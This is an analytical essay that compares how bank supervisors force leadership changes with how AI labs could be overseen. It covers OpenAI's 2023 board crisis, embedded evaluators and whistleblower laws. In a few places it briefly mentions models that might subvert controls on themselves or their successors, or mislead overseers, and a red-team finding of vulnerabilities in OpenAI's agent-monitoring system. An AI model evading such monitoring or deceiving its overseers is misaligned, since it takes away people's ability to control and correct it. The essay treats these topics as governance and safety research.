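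An ordinary regulator, such as a privacy authority, investigates breaches of its rules and imposes fines. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to exist, because it can't take deposits without a license. It also needs the central bank, which holds the accounts that banks use to pay one another and, as lender of last resort, lends to banks that are short of cash when nobody else will. A bank may last only days if the central bank refuses to deal with it.

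Supervisors also see much more than outsiders do. A large American bank has a dedicated team of examiners who read its internal reports and meet its managers all year. Supervisors in several countries have a say in who runs a bank. British regulators must approve a bank's senior executives and can withdraw that approval. American regulators can remove a bank's officers and directors, but usually have to prove misconduct.

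Regulators' most unusual power is to take over a failing bank. On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The FDIC immediately took over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It offered the staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. The bank reopened on Monday with a temporary license, a new chief executive and a government guarantee of all its deposits. A competitor, First Citizens, agreed to buy it two weeks later. US law also lets the FDIC hold suppliers to their contracts, even if those contracts allow them to leave when the bank fails.

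This procedure makes a supervisor's threats more credible, because the authorities lose much less by removing the managers if the bank can open on Monday without them.

### Four companies that changed hands or leaders within days

| Company | What the authorities could use | Time from direct pressure to the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon Brothers, 1991 | Its right to trade with the New York Fed and bid at Treasury auctions | Five days | The chief executive and president resigned |
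| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | No legal power, but the fund was close to default | Five days | Creditors took 90 percent of the fund |
| Barclays, 2012 | Approval of its senior managers | About a day | The chief executive resigned |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Emergency loans, and a takeover if no sale was agreed | Four days | UBS agreed to buy the bank |

Salomon was a securities firm, so it had no insured deposits and no promise of rescue. Its trader Paul Mozer had broken a rule that barred any firm from bidding for more than 35 percent of the government securities in an auction. He did this partly by bidding in customers' names without their permission. Top executives learned of one violation in April 1991 but did not tell the authorities until August. On August 13 the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, wrote that the affair called into question its "continuing business relationship"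 with Salomon. Salomon had traded directly with the Fed as a primary dealer since 1961, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, expected Salomon's directors to read the letter and change the management. The chief executive, John Gutfreund, never showed it to them. Loomis (1997) reports in *Warren Buffett's wild ride at Salomon* that Corrigan took the directors' silence as defiance. Her account is detailed but sympathetic to Warren Buffett, who was a Salomon director and her friend of about 30 years.

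Salomon's lenders moved before its directors did. The firm had $150 billion of assets and only $4 billion of equity, and most of its debts fell due within six months. On August 15 so many investors tried to sell the firm its own notes that it stopped buying after about $700 million. Gutfreund and the president, Thomas Strauss, spoke to Corrigan that evening and told Buffett the next morning that they were resigning. We can't separate the effects of the Fed's pressure from those of the investors' run, and each probably made the other worse.

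Two days later, on Sunday, the Treasury punished Salomon by barring it from all Treasury auctions. Gutfreund and Strauss were already on their way out. Buffett, who had agreed to become interim chairman, told the Treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, that the ban would bankrupt the firm and that the damage would spread around the world. He had decided not to take the job if that happened. About four and a half hours after announcing the ban, the Treasury let Salomon bid for itself again but not for customers. Customers' bids were only a small part of Salomon's auction business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salomon Receives Penalty, Reprieve* (1991). The Treasury said it eased the ban because of the change of management.

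Buffett may have exaggerated the danger, but officials could not safely test his claim before the Tokyo market opened. Their penalty was so large that using it might have hurt everyone else, and they had no procedure for keeping Salomon open if it failed.

John Meriwether, a Salomon executive who also lost his job that weekend, later founded Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences. By the end of August 1998, the fund had lost 52 percent of its value for the year. McDonough (1998), Corrigan's successor, told Congress that the Fed had no regulatory authority over the fund, but he could still bring its creditors together.

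New York Fed officials visited Long-Term Capital Management on September 20 and found that its positions were much larger than the market imagined. On the morning of September 23, a group led by Buffett offered to buy out the partners for $250 million, but the offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m., reportedly because of legal problems. Later that day, 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.625 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* says the partners had to keep running the fund on limited salaries with no bonuses, and report to a committee of the new owners, until the fund had sold most of what it held.

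McDonough said that no Fed official had pressured anyone, and two of the invited firms refused to pay. But the meetings took place at the Fed, and a bank that the Fed supervised might have hesitated to walk out. The creditors also had their own strong reason to agree, since more than 75 firms had contracts with the fund and would all have tried to sell at once if it defaulted. The partners had run out of money and had no better offer left. An official without legal power could therefore arrange a change of ownership, mainly because everyone with a stake expected to lose more without one.

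At Barclays, a conversation was enough to remove the chief executive. In June 2012 the British bank paid fines of $453 million for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. On July 2 Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, summoned the chairman, Marcus Agius. Agius later told a parliamentary committee that King had made clear that the chief executive, Bob Diamond, "no longer had the support of the regulator", according to Central Banking's *Agius confirms BoE governor’s intervention in Barclays*. Diamond resigned the next day.

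King had no statutory power to remove him. The committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, told Channel 4 News that the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank supervisor, did have that power and that King's involvement was regrettable. Dawn reported that King and the authority's chairman, Adair Turner, denied demanding the resignation. The Bank of England called the meeting "fully justified" but said that under a coming reform, a board with outside members would judge whether senior bankers were suitable.

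If Barclays' directors had kept Diamond, the supervisor would have had to build a formal case that he was unfit, and he could have contested it, which might have taken months. The directors gave way at once because a bank constantly has to make requests of its supervisor, and a chief executive whom the supervisor distrusts makes each one harder. Informal pressure works quickly because nobody has to prove anything, which also leaves it open to abuse.

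### Credit Suisse and the bondholders who sued

Credit Suisse customers were withdrawing money fast in March 2023. On March 15 the Swiss authorities promised the bank emergency loans, and by March 19 they had arranged its sale to UBS, its larger rival. The government used emergency powers to let the deal go ahead without a shareholder vote at either bank. UBS paid about 3 billion Swiss francs in its own shares.

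The same day, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its additional tier 1 bonds, a type of debt designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Holders lost 16.5 billion francs, according to the law firm Borel & Barbey (2025). They were furious that shareholders got 3 billion francs, because shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court overturned FINMA's write-off order. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) explains that the bank still met its capital requirements in March 2023, so the conditions for a write-off under the bonds' terms had not been met. The court also found part of the emergency ordinance unconstitutional. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* interprets the judgment as showing how closely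 politicians, FINMA and UBS worked together that weekend.

The judgment decided only the first of about 360 proceedings and left open what should happen to the money. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal, and Lindemann Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the case has reached the Federal Supreme Court. The bondholders might recover money, but a court that rules two and a half years later can't make Credit Suisse an independent bank again or give anyone back control of it. Founders whose lab a government had forced into a merger would be in much the same position.

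### Limiting Wells Fargo's growth without closing it

Supervisors need penalties they can impose without doing too much damage. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said Wells Fargo would not expand until it could do so safely. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

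The limit stayed in force for more than seven years. Wells Fargo could keep serving its customers, so officials never had to worry, as they did at Salomon, that the penalty would cause a crisis. The longer the bank took to improve, the more growth it lost. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025) calculates that other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent from the end of 2017 to March 2025, while Wells Fargo’s barely changed. It had about $1.95 trillion of assets when the limit began, so matching even the slowest-growing of those rivals would have added about $360 billion.

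The Fed also made it fairly clear what Wells Fargo had to do to end the restrictions. It lifted the limit in June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review of the changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). The bank had to complete a second outside review before the Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Still, Wells Fargo took seven years to fix its controls, which is a long time for a bank that was losing business every month. The limit gave managers a strong motive to repair a badly run company, but no guidance on how to do it. Two chief executives also left before Charlie Scharf, who finished the work, arrived in 2019. The case shows that a supervisor can keep up this kind of pressure for years, but it doesn't show that the pressure works quickly.

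### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 warnings and no order

Silicon Valley Bank had resident supervisors with extensive powers, and it failed anyway. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own conduct and counted 31 open warnings at the time of the collapse, three times the average for similar banks. Its published list marks 12 of the 31 as needing immediate attention. Supervisors had issued 54 warnings since 2019.

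Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from startups and their investors, mostly above the insured limit, and put much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose, the securities lost value and the startups began to withdraw cash. On March 9, 2023, after the bank announced that it needed to raise capital, customers withdrew $42 billion.

Some of the 31 warnings were about this weakness. Six, all from November 2021, concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, including its plan for an emergency. But at least a dozen dealt with computer systems, data or who could log in to them, and only one dealt with interest rates. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), supervisors were "plenty assertive – just not about the risks that were SVB’s undoing". That criticism is fair on interest-rate risk but too harsh on withdrawals.

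Supervisors had several chances to do more than warn:

- In November 2021 a new, more experienced team considered lowering the bank's rating for governance. It waited because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory that May.
- From April to December 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says officials could have cited this as a violation but held back because the bank was looking for one.
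- In May 2022 examiners found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit. They could have recommended an order limiting the bank's risks until it fixed them.
- In August 2022 they finally lowered the rating, which created a presumption that an informal enforcement action would follow. The document was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later.
- On December 1, 2022, the team told senior officials that clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5 percent of their balances.

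The bank looked healthy for most of this period, and supervisors thought its profits partly made up for its poor controls. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that, although no formal policy had changed, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than in the past before acting. In 2021 they dropped an enforcement action over the bank's computer systems because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it.

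Too many people also had to agree on enforcement. The San Francisco Fed, two groups in Washington and California's regulator were all involved in drafting the final enforcement document, and they delayed it further to see whether the next examinations would add anything. The team had 15 full-time staff in December 2022, after getting approval for 20. Across the Fed, the number of supervisory staff had fallen by 3 percent since 2016, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

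Officials still disagree about who was to blame for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's top bank supervisor, partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive supervisory policy after 2018. His successor, Michelle Bowman, wanted an independent review, whose initial findings came out in September 2026. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that the new review blames a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the staff, and rejects deregulation as a cause. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) gives Bowman's account of how early supervisors knew of the bank's risks.

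Both reviews may be biased. Barr's was a self-assessment, and Campbell (2026) reports doubts about the second review's neutrality in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. But the two explanations are compatible. If superiors demand more proof before each action, staff will learn to avoid acting, and a later outside reviewer will find a cautious culture. Both reviews also found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

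Bowman concluded in a speech published by the Federal Reserve that "more findings do not equal better supervision". She wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. That would probably have helped with the interest-rate problem. It would have helped less with the six warnings on withdrawals, because those were already material and the bank had still only partly dealt with them 16 months later.

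### Ant Group and power with few legal limits

Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay and had become a huge source of consumer loans. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, and raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering ever. On October 24, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Officials summoned him and two Ant executives on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

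Regulators had real concerns about Ant. It arranged loans on a vast scale but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks bore most of the losses if borrowers did not repay. Officials published draft rules on online lending on the day they summoned Ma. But they had known about Ant's business for years and had approved the listing in October, so Ma's speech very probably affected when they acted.

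Ant then agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 it announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. The company said the change was meant to make its governance more transparent, and no public order required it. That July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion, and the crackdown ended.

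The Chinese authorities stopped Ant's listing in a day, and the Bank of England acted about as fast with Diamond. The cases differ more in what the losing side could do afterwards. Credit Suisse's bondholders went to court and won the first round, and a parliamentary committee questioned King in public. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months and never openly contested his loss of control. A supermajority of votes, like Elon Musk's at SpaceX, would not have protected Ma.

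Because the authorities faced few legal limits, they could take control away from a founder who was still solvent, which none of the other authorities here did. The lack of limits also makes it hard to know whether they were protecting borrowers or punishing a critic. An AI authority with similar freedom could overrule any founder on safety grounds, and could use the same grounds against a founder who had annoyed the government.

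### What would carry over to an AI lab?

A limit on growth is probably the easiest of these powers to copy. A government could freeze the computing power a lab uses for training until outside reviewers confirmed the lab had fixed a problem. Customers would keep the models they already had, so officials could leave the freeze in place without causing a crisis. The freeze would hurt the lab much sooner than the growth limit hurt Wells Fargo, because a lab could fall well behind its competitors in half a year.

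The freeze would also be easier to get around. A bank's assets appear in its audited accounts, and a bank that is barred from adding to them can't easily grow in other ways. But a lab can improve its models with the same number of chips by finding better training methods. And if the frozen lab was more careful than its rivals, holding it back could increase the overall danger.

Emergency lending would be harder to copy for AI labs. The Swiss central bank could keep Credit Suisse running for four days while officials looked for a buyer, but no public body stands ready to supply an AI lab in trouble. Cash might not even be the main problem, since Anthropic has more than it needs for many months. A lab in a leadership crisis would first run short of people willing to work for the new management, and perhaps of computing if a provider opposed that management. A government that owned a large reserve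 of chips could help with the computing, but no authority can create experienced researchers the way a central bank creates money.

Bank supervisors also have an agreed measure of when they must act. The measure is capital, the amount a bank can lose before its depositors and other creditors lose money. In the US, regulators normally take over a bank within 90 days if its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds, but OpenAI wrote them, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change them.

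However, an agreed measure would help less than it might seem. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on the weekend it lost its independence. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors rated its capital satisfactory until it failed, because the official ratio left out most of the losses on its securities. A formal threshold for AI could fail in the same way if nobody had thought to include a lab's main risk in the measure. A threshold would still make it easier for examiners to act against a lab that crossed it, because they would not have to justify every intervention from scratch.

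The comparison with banks is weakest on the takeover itself. Officials can run a failed bank for two weeks because much of the work is routine and thousands of bankers know how to do it. A bank's value lies mostly in loans and deposits, which stay where they are if the managers leave. Nobody has run a frontier lab for long after its leaders were removed against their will. Emmett Shear led OpenAI for three days, which is too short to be much of a test. A temporary manager would have to decide which training runs to continue and whether a model was safe to keep using, with advice from people who might want the old leaders back.

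Parts of the bank procedure could still help. Paying staff extra to stay for 45 days would give a new manager some time, though an engineer who expects shares worth millions would need a much larger bonus than a bank clerk. A law that held cloud providers to their contracts would stop them from using the takeover as a reason to cut off a lab. Legislators would have to pass it before a crisis, since an emergency rule might end up in court, as the Swiss one did.

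Selling the lab to a competitor, as officials did with Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, would be quick but would leave even fewer companies in control of the most capable models. Long-Term Capital Management may be a better example. The partners lost ownership but stayed to do the work that only they understood, under a committee that could see everything they did. This arrangement worked because they were winding the fund down, had little money left and were not trying to hide anything. If a lab's leaders were themselves the danger, keeping them on would be a serious risk, and the committee would need people who could tell when a model or its developers were misleading them.

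## What would let an oversight body make its decisions hold?

The boards of OpenAI and Nvidia had the legal authority to part with their chief executives, but both reversed their decisions within two weeks. An oversight body is binding if its decisions against management take effect and stay in force when management, staff or investors oppose them. That requires more than the legal authority both boards had, and the fights at labs, banks and other companies suggest seven further requirements.

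### What the body needs besides legal authority

An oversight body needs its own access to test results, incident logs and staff, because a body that knows only what management tells it will approve nearly everything. It needs this access all year. If overseers start asking questions only when they are considering a dismissal, management could guess what they are planning, which was a danger for OpenAI's directors in 2023.

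A clear trigger is a condition, agreed beforehand, that obliges the body to act or at least vote. Members then have to decide whether something has happened, which is easier than deciding whether to confront the company. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 open warnings and kept gathering evidence. But somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that makes this judgment about itself will tend to settle doubtful cases in its own favor, even if everyone involved is honest.

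Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Better methods may not arrive soon, so some triggers could be procedural. The body might have to vote whenever staff can't explain an incident within two weeks, or whenever the company refuses data that an evaluator has asked for.

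The body also needs a sanction it would be willing to use. Suppose it thinks a release would do $300 million of expected harm, and its only power is to dismiss the chief executive, which would cost the lab $5 billion. Management can safely ignore the body. If it can also delay the release at a cost of $100 million, the threat is credible. The Treasury's ban on Salomon Brothers lasted a few hours because it might have bankrupted the firm, while the limit on Wells Fargo's growth lasted seven years.

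Management must not be able to remove the oversight body's members. Altman's moves against two of OpenAI's directors in 2023 gave the board a reason to fire him before he could succeed. Someone still has to be able to remove a member who is corrupt or never attends, and a court could do that. A single long term would also help, since a member who can't be reappointed doesn't need to please whoever makes the appointments.

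An oversight body's staff would cost little by a lab's standards. Thirty specialists at $1 million a year each, including computing, would cost $30 million a year. A $750 million endowment could cover that indefinitely by spending 4 percent a year, and the endowment would be less than half a percent of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares. The money must be outside management's control before a dispute begins, because the body may need to pay its own lawyers during one.

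An oversight body that wants to dismiss a chief executive needs a successor who has seen the evidence and agreed to serve. It doesn't need a successor to halt a model, which is a good reason to prefer halts.

Finally, an oversight body needs an ally who controls something the lab can't quickly replace, such as computing power, a license, money or a government's permission. OpenAI's directors had no ally in 2023 comparable to Microsoft, which supported Altman.

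### November 2023 with one thing changed

Nobody can test how that week would have gone under different conditions, so the conclusions here are judgments. A dismissal counts as holding if Altman is still out of the job three months later and OpenAI is still developing models.

Suppose first that the board had published its reasons on Friday, including what Altman had told the directors about safety reviews of GPT-4. Employees would have had something specific to argue about, and some safety researchers would probably have refused to sign the letter. But Sutskever had not checked parts of his memo, and Altman would have attacked those parts first. In the invented model of staff departures, if employees had a strong outside offer, the board also needed to keep about four fifths of them. Publishing would probably have won the directors better terms without changing the result.

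Agreeing on an interim leader in advance would have helped more. Murati, the interim chief executive, rehired Altman and was the first to sign the staff's letter. A successor committed to the decision could have kept Altman out of the company's internal discussions, and the directors would not have been looking for a third chief executive on Sunday night. But Microsoft would still have been hiring, and the employees' share sale would still have been in danger. Nvidia had a capable stand-in for eleven days but still gave way. The dismissal would probably still have failed, though more slowly.

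The effect of a compute contract that followed the board's decision would have depended on its wording. A promise to keep serving whomever the board appointed would have changed little, since there is no public sign that Microsoft threatened to stop. A stronger clause could have barred Microsoft for six months from using OpenAI's technology, or the machines reserved for OpenAI, to set up a team of former OpenAI staff. The engineers could still have taken jobs at Microsoft, because California generally voids contracts that stop people from changing employers. But they would have had to start almost from nothing, and many would probably have waited to see how the new leadership did.

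That clause would probably have made the dismissal hold, but it is less likely that Microsoft would have signed it. OpenAI needed $10 billion in January 2023 and had few other sources, so it would have had to offer something valuable in return, such as a higher cap on Microsoft's profits.

Protecting the staff's shares would have weakened the letter. Suppose the investors had to buy at the agreed price whoever led OpenAI, but only from people who still worked there at closing. An employee has $1 million in shares and an outside offer worth $0.8 million. If the guarantee covers half the shares and the other half loses value as colleagues leave, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *p*) million dollars, where *p* is the fraction who leave. Leaving is then better only once more than 40 percent have gone, compared with 20 percent without the guarantee. The guarantee probably would not have been enough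 by itself, because loyalty to Altman and fear of a collapse would have remained, and some investor would have had to accept the risk of overpaying for a company whose staff might still leave.

A regulator with a bank supervisor's powers could have blocked Altman's return pending an investigation and ordered Microsoft to suspend its offer in the meantime. That probably would have changed the result if the regulator had sided with the board. But an official who had heard only one sentence about candor on Friday might well have told the directors to resign after seeing 700 signatures on Monday. In Nvidia's case, the officials who intervened supported the chief executive. A regulator that had been receiving the board's complaints for months would have been much more likely to back the board.

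The license clause and the regulator look stronger than the other three changes because each could have blocked Microsoft's offer. Without that offer, the employees would still have been angry but would have had no obvious place to go together.

### Evaluators inside the labs

AI companies and lawmakers have built several new forms of oversight since 2023. None of those at the AI labs can stop a release by itself.

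| Device | Information | Can management end it? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Yes | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within an agreed scope | Yes, and the first pilots are short | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Reports from employees and the company | No | Nothing directly, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports from the company | No | Nothing directly, but the state can seek fines |
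| Auditors promised by December 31 | Not yet clear | Probably | Nothing announced |
| Internal audit, as proposed | Continuous access | Only with the board's agreement | Nothing, but the board can act on its reports |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Appeals and cases from Meta | It can't dismiss members | Meta's decisions on individual posts |

Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

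METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

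Outside readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could spare its trustees this by sending them every report unredacted, which would reveal nothing to competitors. The full reports would help the trustees a great deal, since none of the four is an AI safety researcher.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to the labs, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. Gyges also objects to Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government. The accompanying accusation of bad faith goes further than the evidence, but the point about authority is right. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

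Access is a bigger weakness for METR than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to buy what the labs now give it, but it can't buy the right to work inside Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies shaped that exercise, which included a "silent exit option" that let a company leave without its departure warning anyone.

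In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

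Apollo Research had asked for more access than the pilot gave it. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Altman had promised that level of access on September 12. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not keep the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

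Apollo can tell the public about those limits because it insisted on the right to describe them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". An oversight body could build on it with a rule that delays a release if an evaluator says that restrictions prevented it from reaching a conclusion.

Even a small team can find flaws in a company's safeguards. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. They could report the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI decided what to do about them.

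### Whistleblowers and auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

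This gives directors some information that management has not filtered, but it has gaps. The protections do not cover reports to journalists. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected violations of law. The maximum fine for breaking SB 53's safety rules is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

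New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators dropped its whistleblower section before passing it, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The act's main contribution is a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks. The office will not have a bank supervisor's powers over AI labs, but it will work alongside staff who are familiar with those powers.

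In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a team inside each lab that checks whether the lab's risk management works and reports directly to the board. Such teams are standard at large companies. Schuett thinks they could also receive reports from whistleblowers, but he accepts that they add friction, that senior managers can capture them and that their quality depends on the people in them.

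An internal auditor would have been especially useful to OpenAI's old board. The directors needed to know whether the legal department had really said that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. An auditor who asked such questions every month could have asked Jason Kwon without alarming anyone, and the board might not have had to rely on Sutskever's secondhand account.

Six companies promised the White House that they would have auditors by December 31, and those auditors could do similar work from outside. Their effectiveness depends heavily on who can dismiss them and who reads their reports. The deadline may also produce little new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House accord when announcing METR's access, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting the same commitment.

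### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that can overrule the company. It has taken appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020, and Meta has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust and can't dismiss its members, but the trust periodically needs more money.

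Meta doesn't have to follow its Oversight Board's recommendations or its opinions on the company's general policies. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined. Nor did Meta need the board's consent to end its US fact-checking program in 2025.

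Meta obeys the binding rulings partly because each one is such a small burden. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) take up Amodei's question of whether AI companies will learn social media's lessons before a disaster or after one. Both are members of the board, so they naturally think well of it. Still, a narrow power that a company respects for years is worth more than a broad one that fails the first time it is used. An AI lab could start by letting an outside panel decide one factual question, whether a model has crossed a threshold in the lab's own policy. Such a panel could have ruled on the dispute over Anthropic's July models, on which METR could only give an opinion.

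### Do mission guardians do too little or too much?

Legal scholars disagree about whether bodies like these need more power. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons and a "dire warning" from OpenAI's crisis a few weeks after it ended. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, summarizes Tallarita's view as being that no corporate structure can handle a catastrophic risk, so governments will have to.

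The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why the structures fail. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way market pressure makes companies shed their social commitments. Hart and Zingales had shareholders of listed companies in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but they also paid staff and suppliers in shares. These "superstakeholders", as the article calls them, want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

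One remedy the article discusses is to pay staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals. That requires somebody trustworthy to measure safety, and a three-year bonus does little about a danger that may appear in ten years. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a lab has 100 shares and the loan would convert into 25 more. The existing owners' stake would fall from 100 to 80 percent, so they would gain from dropping the mission only if doing so raised the company's value by more than 25 percent. According to the article, private startups probably could not find enough lenders willing to accept low returns for a good cause. Anthropic's listing weakens that objection, since a public company can sell such debt to anyone.

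In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter agree that a company's mission guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 on terms that let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. Unilever then enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

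They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's firing of Sam Altman nearly wiped out investors and may have left the company less safe. They therefore prefer Anthropic's design, which lets a supermajority of stockholders terminate its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Both accounts agree on the basic facts of November 2023 but disagree on whether to strengthen the guardians or restrain them. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with guardians of this kind, and one, Anthropic, has had no public fight. Ben & Jerry's directors settled their conflicts with Unilever in private for about twenty years before the disaster, which suggests the arrangement is more manageable than its critics claim. There is no public case of guardians at a frontier lab wrecking a good product out of zeal. The article on amoral drift therefore describes the labs better so far.

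Fried and Reiter are right, though, about guardians who have only one drastic power. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman or put up with him, and a power to delay a single model would have given them a less drastic option.

Anthropic's "kill switch" has passed from investors to founders and employees, if Mowshowitz reads the company's filing correctly. These holders are superstakeholders in the other article's sense, so the switch could deter trustees from halting a model that most of the staff want to sell.

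### What if the body is wrong, or captured, or alone?

Any body strong enough to bind a lab will sometimes stop a model that would have done good. When Anthropic's models went off the market in June 2026, allied governments reportedly lost tools they used to defend their computers. The best protection against such mistakes is to make decisions expire. A halt might lapse after 30 days unless the body renewed it with written reasons, and the company could appeal to an arbitrator in the meantime. A mistaken halt would then usually last about a month. Dismissing a chief executive is much harder to undo, so it should require a larger majority.

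Capture is harder to prevent because it can happen without any obvious event. Founders choose the first members, the members choose people like themselves, and evaluators come from the same small profession as the staff they evaluate. Splitting appointments among several groups, so that none picks a majority, would help, but it could also cause the kind of deadlock over new directors that OpenAI had in 2023. A court or another outsider would therefore have to fill any seat left empty for too long.

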